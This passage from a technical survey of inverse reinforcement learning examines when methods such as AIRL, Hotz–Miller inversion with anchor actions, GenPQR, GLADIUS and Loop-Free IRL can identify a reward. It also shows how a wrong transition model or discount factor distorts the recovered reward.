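### If the reward depends on the action

If g can depend on the action as well as the state, the full shaping ambiguity returns, because for any function h, some g(s,a) makes the score exactly right. With h = 0, g is the advantage, which is the reward that failed in the swapped world. Splitting the score into g and h therefore cannot identify the reward unless g depends only on the state.

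This is a real assumption about the task, and a penalty for fuel or motor effort would violate it. Cao and colleagues show how to test it for a soft-optimal expert. A state-only reward can explain the expert's behaviour if and only if some function v of the state satisfies

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ(E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,b])

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. In the two-state world, this means that the log-odds of choosing s2 over s1 as the next state must be the same in both states. Under the true reward they are 0.9 in each. Under the reward (0, 0, 1, −1), which penalises "back", they are 0.56 in s1 and 2.56 in s2, so no state-only reward fits.

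The agent can pass the test even when the assumption is false. If the designers had trained it on the advantage reward, (−0.9, 0, 0, −0.9), its behaviour would still pass, and AIRL would return a state-only reward that they never used.

More varied data can replace the assumption. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, or two discount factors, can determine even an action-dependent reward up to a constant. In the two-state world, observing the soft agent at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 is enough. In their simulation with 10 states and five actions, fitting the behaviour at γ = 0.95 alone reproduced the policy but not the reward. Adding the behaviour at γ = 0.25 recovered the reward up to a constant and a small numerical error.

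### If transitions are random

Random transitions cause two problems. The first is that the score f depends on the next state, but its target, log π(a|s), does not. If "go" fails 20% of the time, f takes one value when it succeeds and another when it fails. The two values are equal only if h(s1) = h(s2), but then f is the same for "go" and "stay". So no choice of g and h gives D = 0.5 on every transition. Fu and colleagues interpret f in such environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Kang describes a fix by Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), who replace h(s′) with its average under a learned model of the dynamics.

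That repair doesn't solve the second problem, which is that two actions can have the same average potential even when the potential varies between states. Consider three linked states, x, y and z, with γ = 0.9. In every state, one action leads to x or z with equal probability, and the other leads to y. Adding 0.9 to the reward in x and subtracting 0.1 in y and 1.1 in z changes the average reward in the next state by −0.1 for both actions, so the agent behaves as before. But if a new environment let it choose x directly, the changed reward would add a false incentive to do so.

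Theorem 5.1 doesn't explicitly require deterministic dynamics, so this example contradicts it. Cao and colleagues noticed the gap and gave a simpler counterexample. If the agent has only one action, and that action can lead to any state, then all states are linked, but the agent's behaviour gives no information about the reward.

They also show that a state-only reward can be determined up to a constant if and only if no non-constant function of the state has the same expected next value under every action. In a deterministic world, this is equivalent to all states being linked. The equivalence also holds in a stochastic world if the actions in each state produce as many linearly independent next-state distributions as there are possible next states. The example with x, y and z doesn't meet this condition, because it has only two distributions for three next states.

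Cao and colleagues object that the trajectory model in maximum-entropy IRL treats the demonstrator as short-sighted. This objection also applies to AIRL, because Fu and colleagues derive their classifier from that model. Fu and colleagues' version also weights each trajectory by its transition probabilities. The model matches a soft agent's behaviour when transitions are deterministic, but gives too much weight to lucky outcomes when they are random. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that yields 2 or 0 with equal probability. A soft agent takes the gamble half the time. Under the trajectory model, it does so 61% of the time and wins 88% of those gambles.

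Kang concludes that AIRL's f is an advantage-like quantity that explains the policy, and that recovering the reward requires a separate argument about g and h. This objection rules out treating f as the true reward, but it does not affect the result for deterministic environments.

### If some states are unlinked or missing from the data

Fu and colleagues' three-state example does not satisfy their own decomposability condition. The agent alternates between S and either A or B, so it never chooses between S and the other two states. Suppose we add 5 to the reward in S and subtract 5 in A and B, which gives rewards of 5, −4 and −6. A round trip still earns 1 through A or −1 through B, so the agent behaves as before. In a new environment that let it stay in S, it would stay and collect 5 at every step, although the true reward there is 0. Kang warns that deterministic systems with little branching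 often fail the condition.

Recovering a state's reward also requires demonstrations with transitions both into and out of that state. If the agent starts in a state and never returns to it, the data determine g − h there but not g alone. If a state appears only at the end of recorded transitions, the data don't constrain its reward at all.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more optimistic. They consider the decomposability condition too restrictive and hard to check. They instead require P − I to have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states, P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states, averaged over the expert's actions, and I is the identity matrix. Assuming the analyst doesn't know P, they model it as a random matrix in which every set of transition probabilities is equally likely. As n grows,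 P − I almost certainly has exactly one singular value of zero, and the rest approach 1. The condition therefore holds with high probability, even if the analyst knows about a few obstacles. They conclude that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL, not from AIRL itself.

The rank condition is too weak to support this conclusion. It holds whenever the expert can reach every state from every other, as in the three-state example, where the reward is still ambiguous. The error comes from averaging the shaping equation over the expert's actions. This discards the requirement that every action have the same expected potential, which limits the shaping. The remaining equations relate an unknown potential to an unknown change in reward, and the proof solves them only for a change of zero.

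Their optimism may still be justified for randomly generated environments. If the agent has at least two actions with independently drawn transition matrices, Cao and colleagues' exact condition holds with probability 1. But in a maze or a robot control task, each state leads to only a few nearby states, so a result about dense random matrices is weak evidence about such environments.

### If training stops short of the optimum

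A classifier trained to its optimum sets D/(1 − D) to the ratio between how often a transition occurs in the expert's data and in the learner's. In AIRL this quantity equals exp f divided by π(a|s). If d(s) is the share of time spent in state s, solving for f gives

f = log π_expert(a|s) + log[d_expert(s)/d_learner(s)]

The second term disappears only when the learner visits each state as often as the expert does. Until then, g includes a bonus for states that the learner visits too rarely. In the two-state world, a soft expert that starts in s1 spends 36% of its discounted time there, while a coin-tossing learner spends 55%. If training stopped with this learner, a perfect classifier would make the reward 1.78 higher in s2 than in s1, when the true difference is 1.

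The optimum is hard to reach in practice because AIRL has the same unstable alternating training as GAIL. Kang notes that AIRL also needs fresh experience from each new policy, so it can't learn from a fixed dataset alone.

Fu and colleagues describe a related problem with transfer. Once the learner stops making a particular mistake, the classifier is no longer trained on examples of it and can stop penalising it. A new agent then has difficulty learning from the final reward, because it starts out making the old mistakes. To reduce the problem, they trained the classifier on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

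### The 2017 experiments

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on tasks where they knew the true reward but hid it from the algorithm. The first test used randomly generated worlds with 16 states and four actions, where acting in one state earned a reward of 1. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead. They then changed the transition matrix and computed a new policy from each reward. The state-only reward gave optimal performance, while the action-dependent reward gave a policy only marginally better than random.

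This is the most direct evidence in the paper because it compares the recovered rewards with the true ones. The setting was also favourable, since random transitions with four actions usually satisfy Cao and colleagues' condition.

The second test used a maze in which a moving point had to reach a goal. During training, the agent had to pass a wall on the left. Fu and colleagues then moved the wall so that a new agent had to pass on the right. State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently led new agents to the goal. The action-dependent rewards encouraged agents to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked.

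In the third test, AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. After shrinking and disabling the ant's two front legs, Fu and colleagues trained a new agent on the recovered reward. The table gives average scores over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single transitions.

| Method | Score with the disabled ant |
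|---|---|
| New agent trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New agent trained on state-only AIRL's reward | 130.3 |
| New agent trained on state-only GAN-GCL's reward | −43.4 |
| New agent trained on action-dependent GAN-GCL's reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy from the original ant | −58.8 |

The agent trained on AIRL's reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. The original ant ran sideways, so the reward must have encouraged forward movement, not just a particular gait. However, the agent earned only about two-fifths of the score achievable with the true reward. The experiment doesn't show whether the recovered reward was wrong or just hard to learn from.

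The comparison with GAIL shows that copying the old policy fails, which is unsurprising because that policy was not retrained with the disabled legs. GAN-GCL is a fairer comparison, but it already imitated the original ant poorly, scoring 461 against AIRL's 1,239. In the continuous-control experiments, g was a linear function, so AIRL's rewards came from a narrower set than the theorems require.

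The state-only restriction can also make imitation worse. With 50 demonstrations and no change of environment, unrestricted AIRL scored 1,840 on Half-Cheetah, close to the expert's 1,811, but state-only AIRL scored 892, possibly because standard versions of this task penalize motor effort, which depends on the action.

### Later tests of transfer

In *oIRL*, Venuto, Precup and colleagues (2020) used AIRL as a baseline on two altered ants. On the ant with legs twice the normal length, AIRL scored −11.6, compared with 142.9 for an agent trained on the true reward. On the ant with one shortened leg, the scores were 134.3 and 335.4. But the researchers moved AIRL's trained policy directly to the new body instead of training a new agent on the recovered reward, so the low scores are better evidence about the policy than about the reward.

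Zhang and colleagues trained new agents on five transfer tasks, three that changed the maze and two that changed the ant's legs. They compared PPO with Soft Actor-Critic both for learning the reward and for training the new agent. Learning the reward with PPO and training the new agent with Soft Actor-Critic worked best, and came close to training on the true reward in all five tasks. When they used Soft Actor-Critic to learn the reward, transfer was poor whichever algorithm trained the new agent.

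They attribute this to Soft Actor-Critic reusing experience from older policies. The reuse makes training a new agent efficient but adds variance to the updates while AIRL is still learning the reward.

These results suggest that part of the shortfall in 2017 came from the training algorithms, not from the shaping ambiguity. But they don't support the rank condition over the original decomposability condition, because both predict good transfer in the environments tested. Fu and colleagues report that their maze and ant environments satisfy decomposability, and Zhang and colleagues used close variants of them.

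## Estimating the policy first and solving for the reward afterwards

An ordinary classifier can estimate from the demonstrations how likely the expert is to take each action, without AIRL's adversarial training. Several methods first fit these action probabilities, then solve for Q-values that would explain them and compute the reward with the inverse Bellman operator. They don't need to retrain a policy each time the reward estimate changes. But action probabilities don't determine the level of the Q-values in any state, so each method has to set it by assumption.

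### Bus engines and anchor actions

The staged approach comes from econometrics. In 1987 the economist John Rust modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to replace a bus's engine or keep it running. The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last replacement. Zurcher also knew things the records left out, such as a mechanic's opinion, and Rust represented these as random shocks to the payoff of each action. With the distribution Rust chose for the shocks, the action probabilities are those of a soft agent.

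Rust estimated the payoffs with a nested loop. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for a given set of costs, and the outer loop adjusts the costs so that the predicted choices better fit the recorded ones. Kang considers this statistically sound but computationally demanding, because the inner loop usually needs a grid of states. A grid over one variable, mileage, is manageable, but six variables with 20 grid points each make 64 million states.

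In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way around the inner loop. For a soft agent log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so comparing two actions in the same state removes V:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

Hotz–Miller inversion uses estimated choice probabilities to recover the differences in value between actions. For example, if Zurcher keeps engines of a certain mileage 90% of the time, keeping one is worth log 9 = 2.20 more to him than replacing it.

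These differences leave one unknown number per state. Magnac and Thesmar supplied it in 2002 with an anchor action, an action whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. Call the anchor action a₀ and its known reward r₀(s). The softmax formula and the Bellman equation each give an expression for its Q-value:

- Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s)
- Q(s,a₀) = r₀(s) + γE[V(s′)|s,a₀]

Setting them equal gives an equation for V alone:

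V(s) = r₀(s) − log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)|s,a₀]

This equation has the form of the Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and earns r₀(s) − log π(a₀|s) at each step. It therefore has exactly one solution, and the unknown reward doesn't appear in it. Solving for V gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s), and applying the inverse Bellman operator to Q gives the reward.

Suppose a world has a single state, where the agent chooses one action with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Let γ = 0.9 and make the rarer action the anchor, with a reward of 0. The equation becomes V = −log 0.2 + 0.9V, so V = 1.609/0.1 = 16.09. The Q-values are 16.09 + log 0.8 = 15.87 and 16.09 + log 0.2 = 14.48. Subtracting 0.9 × 16.09 = 14.48 from each gives a reward of 0 for the anchor and 1.386 for the other action, which is log 4, the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. Both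 actions lead back to the same state, so the difference in their Q-values equals the difference in their rewards.

Replacing the engine is a convenient anchor because a new engine's future doesn't depend on the old one's mileage. If replacement also costs the same at any mileage, only the term −log π(a₀|s) in V(s) varies with mileage. If Zurcher replaces 1% of engines at one mileage and 10% at another, the first state is worth log 10 ≈ 2.30 more than the second.

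Accounts differ on which payoff Rust took as given. Kang describes the replacement cost as part of the model's specification, but van der Laan and colleagues describe it as a coefficient to estimate after setting another reward to zero. In both accounts, the records don't determine all the payoffs.

For more complicated problems, an analyst can solve the anchor equation by simulation, adding up r₀(s) − log π(a₀|s) along trajectories. Kang warns that every step must use the anchor action, since following the expert's policy would solve a different equation. The simulation also needs a model of the dynamics, which is hard to estimate with many state variables, and the model's errors build up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Hotz and Miller's approach therefore avoids Rust's computational problem but introduces a statistical one. Adusumilli and Eckardt later replaced the simulation with temporal-difference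 learning, which needs no model of the dynamics. But its simplest form can diverge, because the recorded states come from the expert's behaviour and not from an agent that always takes the anchor action.

### When the anchor reward is wrong

If the assumed anchor reward is wrong, the method returns a shaped version of the truth, and we can work out which one. Let d(s) be the anchor's true reward minus its assumed reward, and let Φ(s) be the true soft value minus the recovered one. Subtracting the anchor equation with the assumed reward from the one with the true reward removes log π and leaves

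Φ(s) = d(s) + γE[Φ(s′)|s,a₀]

So Φ(s) is the discounted sum of d that an agent collects by starting in s and always taking the anchor action. The recovered Q-function is Q − Φ, and the recovered reward is r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), which is potential-based shaping with potential Φ.

An error that is the same in every state does little harm, because it shifts every recovered reward by the same amount, but an error that varies between states can grow. In the two-state example, suppose the analyst uses "stay" as the anchor and assumes it gives a reward of 0 in both states. This is right in s1 but too low by 1 in s2. If the agent stays in s2 forever, the discounted errors add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the potential is 0 in s1 and 10 in s2. The recovered rewards, in the usual order, are (0, 9, 0, −9) instead of (0, 0, 1, 1). It looks as if the designers rewarded the agent for moving to s2 and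 penalised it for leaving, when they had rewarded it for being there.

If the dynamics change so that "stay" and "go" swap their effects in s1, an agent trained on the recovered reward chooses "go" forever, collecting a reward of 9 at every step and never reaching s2.

Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, because some reward satisfies it whatever the agent's preferences. That is convenient for estimation, but it also means that no behaviour could be evidence against the assumption, so the choice of anchor reward must be justified by knowledge of the task. A popular choice is to give "do nothing" a reward of zero. This is doubtful in medicine, where leaving a patient untreated is worse in some states than in others.

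### Deep Inverse Q-learning

Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, brought Hotz–Miller inversion into deep reinforcement learning without using an anchor. They assume that the expert's action probabilities are the softmax of its ordinary optimal Q-values, so the Bellman equation uses the maximum and not the log-sum-exp. With known dynamics, their method starts at the terminal states and works backwards:

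1. For each action, compute η(s,a), the log-probability of the action minus the discounted value of what follows it.
2. Find rewards for which r(s,a) − η(s,a) is the same for every action in the state.
3. Add the discounted future value to each reward to get the Q-values, and move on to the preceding states.

If the environment has loops or never ends, the method repeats these steps until the estimates converge. The version for unknown dynamics learns the future value from recorded transitions. The deep version uses neural networks to estimate the action probabilities, the Q-functions and the reward.

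Kalweit and colleagues conclude that the method recovers the true reward in closed form if the data come from such an expert. The shaping theorem shows that this is not true in general, and the gap in their argument is in step 2. Adding 5 to the reward of every action in a state keeps r − η equal across actions, so the equations determine only the differences between those rewards. Kalweit and colleagues prove that a solution always exists, but not that it is unique.

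The level of the reward in each state therefore depends on the solver. A standard least-squares solver picks the smallest solution, whose rewards sum to zero in each state. For an expert of this kind in the two-state world, it returns (−0.45, 0.45, 0.45, −0.45). These rewards reproduce the expert's action probabilities exactly but no longer show that s2 is the better state. In the sampled version, the level depends on the initial estimates and the order of the updates.

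This matters less for Kalweit and colleagues, who wanted to add safety rules that the demonstrations didn't follow. They learn a second Q-function whose maximum is taken only over permitted actions. Shaping doesn't change how policies rank, so it doesn't change which permitted policy is best. In a traffic simulator, the constrained method learned to change lanes competently from the equivalent of 30 minutes of driving data. On Objectworld, a standard grid-world benchmark, the methods ran up to several orders of magnitude faster than maximum-entropy IRL, which has to solve the decision problem again for each candidate reward.

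### Classification followed by regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states the normalisation openly and allows many more kinds. The analyst chooses a reference policy μ and specifies g(s), the average reward that μ would earn in each state. An anchor action is the special case in which μ always takes that action. The method, GenPQR (generalised policy-to-Q-to-reward), has three steps:

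1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, log π(a|s).
2. Treat log π(a|s) − g(s) as a reward and estimate the Q-function of μ under it. This takes repeated regressions, each of which predicts the current reward plus the discounted Q-value at the next state.
3. Subtract μ's average Q-value in each state and add g(s).

The method works because log π is a shaped version of the true reward, so both have the same advantage under μ. When g is zero, step 3 returns that advantage.

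The choice of μ and g strongly affects the result. The table shows the results of four choices for the soft agent in the two-state world.

| Assumption | s1, stay | s1, go | s2, stay | s2, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying pays 0 in s1 and 1 in s2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Staying pays 0 in both states | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| The two actions' rewards average 0 in both states | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
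| The agent's own policy earns an average of 0 in s1 and 1 in s2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The assumption in the last row can sometimes be based on data. An analyst may have a second dataset that records states and outcomes, but not actions, from people who follow the same policy. The average outcome in each state is then g(s), and the agent's policy serves as μ. The two datasets together determine the reward, though neither is enough alone. In medicine, historical outcomes under standard care could serve as the second dataset.

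For many purposes the choice doesn't matter. The paper proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits the behaviour, if the dynamics and the discount stay fixed. Under all four rewards in the table, moving from s1 to s2 and staying there beats remaining in s1 by exactly 9. The difference is also 9 with log π as the reward, where the two plans are worth −3.41 and −12.41. An analyst who only wants to compare policies in the original environment can therefore skip the normalisation after training the classifier. The exact reward matters for predictions under new dynamics or a new discount, and for interpreting the reward itself.

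The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and colleagues (2020) that requires a fixed anchor action and learns Q-values only from transitions where the expert took that action. The test environment is synthetic, with deterministic transitions and an anchor whose true reward is zero. With 200 demonstrations and a rare anchor, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 against DeepPQR's 2.60, and its correlation with the true reward was 0.66 against 0.46. With 2,500 demonstrations and a common anchor, the errors were 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR, and both correlations were 0.73. As the number of actions grew to 40, each action became rarer in the data, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

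In a test with 20 actions, GenPQR had an error of 0.44 with the anchor alone, and adding 5,000 trajectories of outcome data reduced it to 0.21. These results are good evidence that GenPQR uses the data more efficiently. They don't show how it performs when the normalisation is wrong, because the assumed values of μ and g were correct or came from unbiased data.

Classifier errors are a problem when the expert almost never takes some action, because the logarithm turns a small error in a tiny probability into a large error in the reward. For example, estimating 0.001 as 0.0001 lowers log π by 2.3. The paper suggests keeping the estimated probabilities away from zero, which limits the error but understates how bad the rare actions are.

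### GLADIUS

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues proposed GLADIUS in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025). It merges the estimation of the policy and the values into one training objective and leaves only the reward for afterwards. Kang's lecture note derives the objective from the two facts behind the anchor method. The expert's choices determine the differences between Q-values in a state, and the Bellman equation for the anchor action determines their level. GLADIUS therefore trains a single Q-network on the sum of two losses:

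- the negative log-probability that the softmax of Q gives to the expert's actions
- the squared error in the Bellman equation, counted only on transitions where the expert took the anchor action

Neither loss contains an unknown reward, since the anchor's reward is known. In the one-state example, the first loss is smallest when the Q-values differ by log 4, and the second is zero when the anchor's Q-value equals 0.9V. Only Q-values of 15.87 and 14.48 satisfy both conditions.

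Random transitions bias the second loss, as they do IQ-Learn's penalty. GLADIUS corrects this with a second network, ζ(s,a), which learns the average of V(s′) for each state and action. Training alternates between a regression step for ζ and a gradient step for Q. Afterwards the reward is

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a)

so ζ also replaces the model of the dynamics that Hotz and Miller's approach needs. The regression for ζ uses transitions with every action, which allows the method to recover rewards for actions other than the anchor.

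Kang shows that, with unlimited data, any Q-function minimising the objective equals the expert's true soft Q-function wherever the expert goes, provided the anchor reward is right. The training problem isn't convex, but gradient descent still reaches the best solution under a weaker condition on the shape of the objective, which holds for suitable linear models and sufficiently wide neural networks. Like DeepPQR, GLADIUS learns the level of the Q-values only from anchor transitions, so a rare anchor probably causes similar problems. A soft expert takes the anchor with positive probability in every state, but a finite dataset may contain few examples of it.

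### Loop-Free IRL

Counting or classifying actions works when there are only a few. For a robot arm with continuous joint movements, *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a diffusion policy, which generates an action by repeatedly adjusting random noise towards what the expert would do. The direction of adjustment approximates the gradient of log π(a|s), which measures how the action's log-probability changes when the action changes slightly.

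For a soft agent this is also the gradient of Q, because V(s) doesn't depend on the action. (A temperature other than 1 rescales it.) The relation is the continuous counterpart of Hotz–Miller inversion, with slopes in place of differences. Loop-Free IRL uses it in three stages, each of which runs once:

1. Train a Q-network whose slopes match those from the diffusion policy, and fit a value network to its log-sum-exp.
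2. Learn an offset b(s) to add to all the Q-values in each state, and refit the value network.
3. Compute Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for each recorded transition, and train a reward network on the results.

Behaviour doesn't determine the offset, which sets the level of the Q-values. Chen and colleagues calibrate it at absorbing states, such as the end of a completed task, where the reward stays at zero and the Q-values must therefore be zero. Elsewhere they choose the offset that keeps the implied rewards small, with a further penalty on the offset itself. The calibration fixes the potential only at the absorbing states. At all other states the potential depends on the choice of penalty, much as it depends on the regulariser in IQ-Learn, so the method doesn't identify a unique reward.

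The first stage also requires the expert's action to have a higher Q-value than slightly altered versions of it. This departs from the soft model, in which an expert sometimes takes an action that a small change would improve.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with eight others on simulated tasks: three mazes, a kitchen with four subtasks, a robot hand that manipulates a pen, and Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They report that it was two to three times as fast as the fastest competitor on each task. The table gives the times, which include training the diffusion policy, and the Pearson correlation between recovered and true rewards.

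| Task | Hours, Loop-Free IRL | Hours, fastest other method | Correlation, Loop-Free IRL | Correlation, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Push-T | 0.62 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The exact ratios range from 1.7 on the large maze to 3.2 on the small one. An analyst who already has a diffusion policy saves more, with a ratio of up to about five on the small maze. The gains in accuracy over the best competitor are smaller, but no single competitor is close on every task. The average correlation was 0.77 for Loop-Free IRL, 0.69 for the next best method and 0.53 for IQ-Learn.

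These correlations compare individual state-action pairs, which is a harder test than comparing episode totals, as Garg and colleagues did. On the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues also trained new agents on the recovered rewards, and those agents matched or nearly matched the best alternatives. They tested the agents in the original environments, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to other environments.

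Removing the offset made the results worse on every task tested. In theory, a wrong offset only shapes the reward and shouldn't change the best policy. One possible explanation is that, in tasks that end, shaping preserves the best policy only if the potential is zero at the end, which the calibration enforces. The offset may also make the reward easier to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

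The method never interacts with the environment during training, but it needs a second dataset from a reference policy, for example one that acts at random. It also depends on having enough demonstrations, and performance fell when Chen and colleagues used only half or a quarter of them.

### Confidence intervals

Most IRL methods return a reward with no indication of its statistical uncertainty. Van der Laan and colleagues provide 95% confidence intervals for the normalised rewards, the value of a given policy, the difference in value between two policies, and the value of an agent that reoptimises after losing some of its options.

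Van der Laan and colleagues start from log π, as GenPQR does. Inserting machine-learning estimates of the policy and the Q-function directly into a formula for the target quantity gives a biased result, because these estimates are smoothed. They add a correction that cancels the main part of the bias, and fit the estimates on different parts of the data from those used for the final average. The corrected estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, so its 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The theory requires the expert to take every action with at least some fixed positive probability.

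In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014. The intervals contained the true value in 97% of runs for that policy and in 94% for a reoptimising agent. With 2,500 or 5,000 trajectories, coverage was between 90% and 94%, so the intervals were slightly too narrow.

They also reanalysed two classic economic datasets. One covers 731 episodes of illness among American workers in 1987. Each day, the worker decided whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. At γ = 0.9, the model predicts that ruling out doctor's visits for the first three days would reduce the discounted number of visits by 0.225, with an interval from 0.198 to 0.251. The other dataset covers 2,104 couples and their choice of contraception. Ruling out sterilisation would change the discounted number of births by only −0.006, with an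 interval from −0.018 to 0.006, mainly because couples would switch to temporary methods.

At γ = 0.9, ruling out early doctor's visits raises the workers' estimated value by 0.383, with an interval from 0.310 to 0.455. This figure counts only the reward r(s,a) and leaves out the random shocks, which represent a worker's unrecorded reasons for seeing a doctor on a particular day. When the shocks are included, removing an option can't make an optimising agent better off, so the increase doesn't mean that the workers would be better off without early visits.

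The intervals measure only sampling error, with the normalisation, the softmax model and the discount held fixed. Van der Laan and colleagues set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero and estimated the reward for staying at home without seeing one, on the first day of illness. The estimate was 0.18 at γ = 0.9 (interval −0.08 to 0.43, which includes zero) and 0.86 at γ = 0.99 (interval 0.35 to 1.37). The value difference between the two policies, which doesn't depend on the normalisation, changed only from 0.383 to 0.409.

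## What a wrong transition model or discount does to the recovered reward

In the study of ill workers, the estimated reward for staying at home depended on the assumed discount. This dependence remains even if the learned Q-function is exact, because the inverse Bellman operator subtracts γE[V(s′)] from Q(s,a), and the analyst has to supply both γ and the transition model used to compute the expectation.

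### Two error formulas

Suppose the analyst has the exact Q-function and the right V, but uses a transition model P̂ when the true dynamics are P. The recovered reward is Q(s,a) − γE_P̂[V(s′)], the true reward is Q(s,a) − γE_P[V(s′)], and the error is the difference:

recovered − true = γ(E_P[V(s′)] − E_P̂[V(s′)])

If the dynamics are right but the analyst uses a discount of γ̂ instead of γ, the same subtraction gives

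recovered − true = (γ − γ̂)E[V(s′)]

The table applies these formulas to the optimal critic of the two-state example, whose state values are 9 and 10.

| Analyst's assumption | s1, stay | s1, go | s2, stay | s2, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model and discount | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Go" succeeds half the time | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| "Stay" and "go" swap effects in s1 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| γ̂ = 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
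| γ̂ = 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

In the second row, the analyst expects "go" to lead to an average value of 9.5, when it actually leads to 10. Discounted by 0.9, the analyst's figure is 8.55, which is 0.45 less than the critic's Q-value of 9, and the formula counts that difference as immediate reward. The recovered reward is always too high when the analyst underestimates the average value an action leads to, and too low when they overestimate it.

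The reward error from a wrong transition model depends on how much the values of the confused states differ, so confusing two equally valuable states does no harm. For example, if "go" succeeds 80% of the time, the two values are 8.78 and 10, and an estimate of the success rate from 100 attempts is typically off by about 0.04. The reward is then off by 0.9 × 0.04 × 1.22, or about 0.04. The formula also applies to methods that learn the dynamics and the Q-function together, as Kuchko does for stopping problems by repeatedly refitting each to the other. Any reward computed from the pair includes the error from the learned model.

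A wrong discount, by contrast, affects every action, and the error grows with the values. An agent that collects a constant reward r forever has a value of r/(1 − γ), so the analyst recovers r(1 − γ̂)/(1 − γ). If the true discount is 0.999 and the analyst assumes 0.99, the recovered reward is ten times too large. Much of this error may be constant, and a constant error matters only if the agent can end the task. With γ̂ = 0.8, the errors in the table are all 0.9 or 1.0, so only the difference of 0.1 can affect behaviour.

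When values are positive, too low a discount adds a bonus to the recovered reward for reaching valuable states, and too high a discount adds a penalty. At γ̂ = 0.99, the action with the highest recovered reward is "back", which takes the agent out of the only state where it earns any reward.

### Why the Q-function doesn't reveal the mistake

As an earlier section showed, the inverse Bellman operator always returns a reward that fits the Q-function, even under the wrong dynamics or discount. With the rewards for γ̂ = 0.8, staying in s2 forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, and going there from s1 is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. These values match the critic's, so the mistake affects planning only when someone uses the reward with a different model or discount, including the correct one.

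A second critic can reveal the error if the agent learned it in the same environment and from the same reward. With γ̂ = 0.8, the coin-toss critic gives rewards of 0.45, 0.55, 1.55 and 1.45, while the optimal critic gives 0.9, 1.0, 2.0 and 1.9. The two critics also determine the discount, because both must give the same reward for staying in s1. Setting 8.1 − 9γ = 4.05 − 4.5γ gives γ = 0.9.

Comparing these two critics doesn't reveal a wrong transition model, however. The optimal values exceed the coin-toss values by 4.5 in both states, so a wrong belief about where an action leads changes both recovered rewards equally. If the analyst uses the right discount but believes that "go" succeeds half the time, both critics give the same wrong reward of 0.45 for it.

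### How a small mismatch can reverse the task

None of the errors in the table changes the best policy in the original environment. But the formulas multiply the analyst's mistake by values or differences in value, which can be far larger than the task's rewards.

Suppose the designers of the two-state task shaped its reward with a potential of 0 in s1 and −179 in s2. The training rewards are then 0, −161.1, 18.9 and 180, in the usual order. The agent still goes to s2 and stays there, but its values are now 9 in s1 and 189 in s2. An analyst has the exact critic but assumes a discount of γ̂ = 0.91 instead of the true 0.9. The error in each recovered reward is −0.01 × V(s′), which is −0.09 for actions that lead to s1 and −1.89 for actions that lead to s2. The recovered rewards are −0.09, −162.99, 17.01 and 179.91.

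These small changes reverse the task at the true discount. Under the recovered reward, moving from s1 to s2 and staying there is worth −9.9, while remaining in s1 is worth −0.9. The STARC distance between the recovered and true rewards is 1, the maximum.

Skalse and Abate prove general theorems of this kind for rewards inferred from behaviour. One theorem covers transfer, where an analyst infers a reward using the right discount γ₁ and someone else then plans with it at a different discount γ₂. For any original behaviour, some of the rewards that fit it are as far apart as the STARC scale allows when compared at γ₂. This holds however close the two discounts are, provided only that actions affect the next state somewhere, since otherwise there is nothing to plan.

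The reason is that shaping is harmless only at the discount for which someone constructed it. At γ₂, a shaping term built for γ₁ splits into two parts:

γ₁E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = {γ₂E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)} + (γ₁ − γ₂)E[Φ(s′)]

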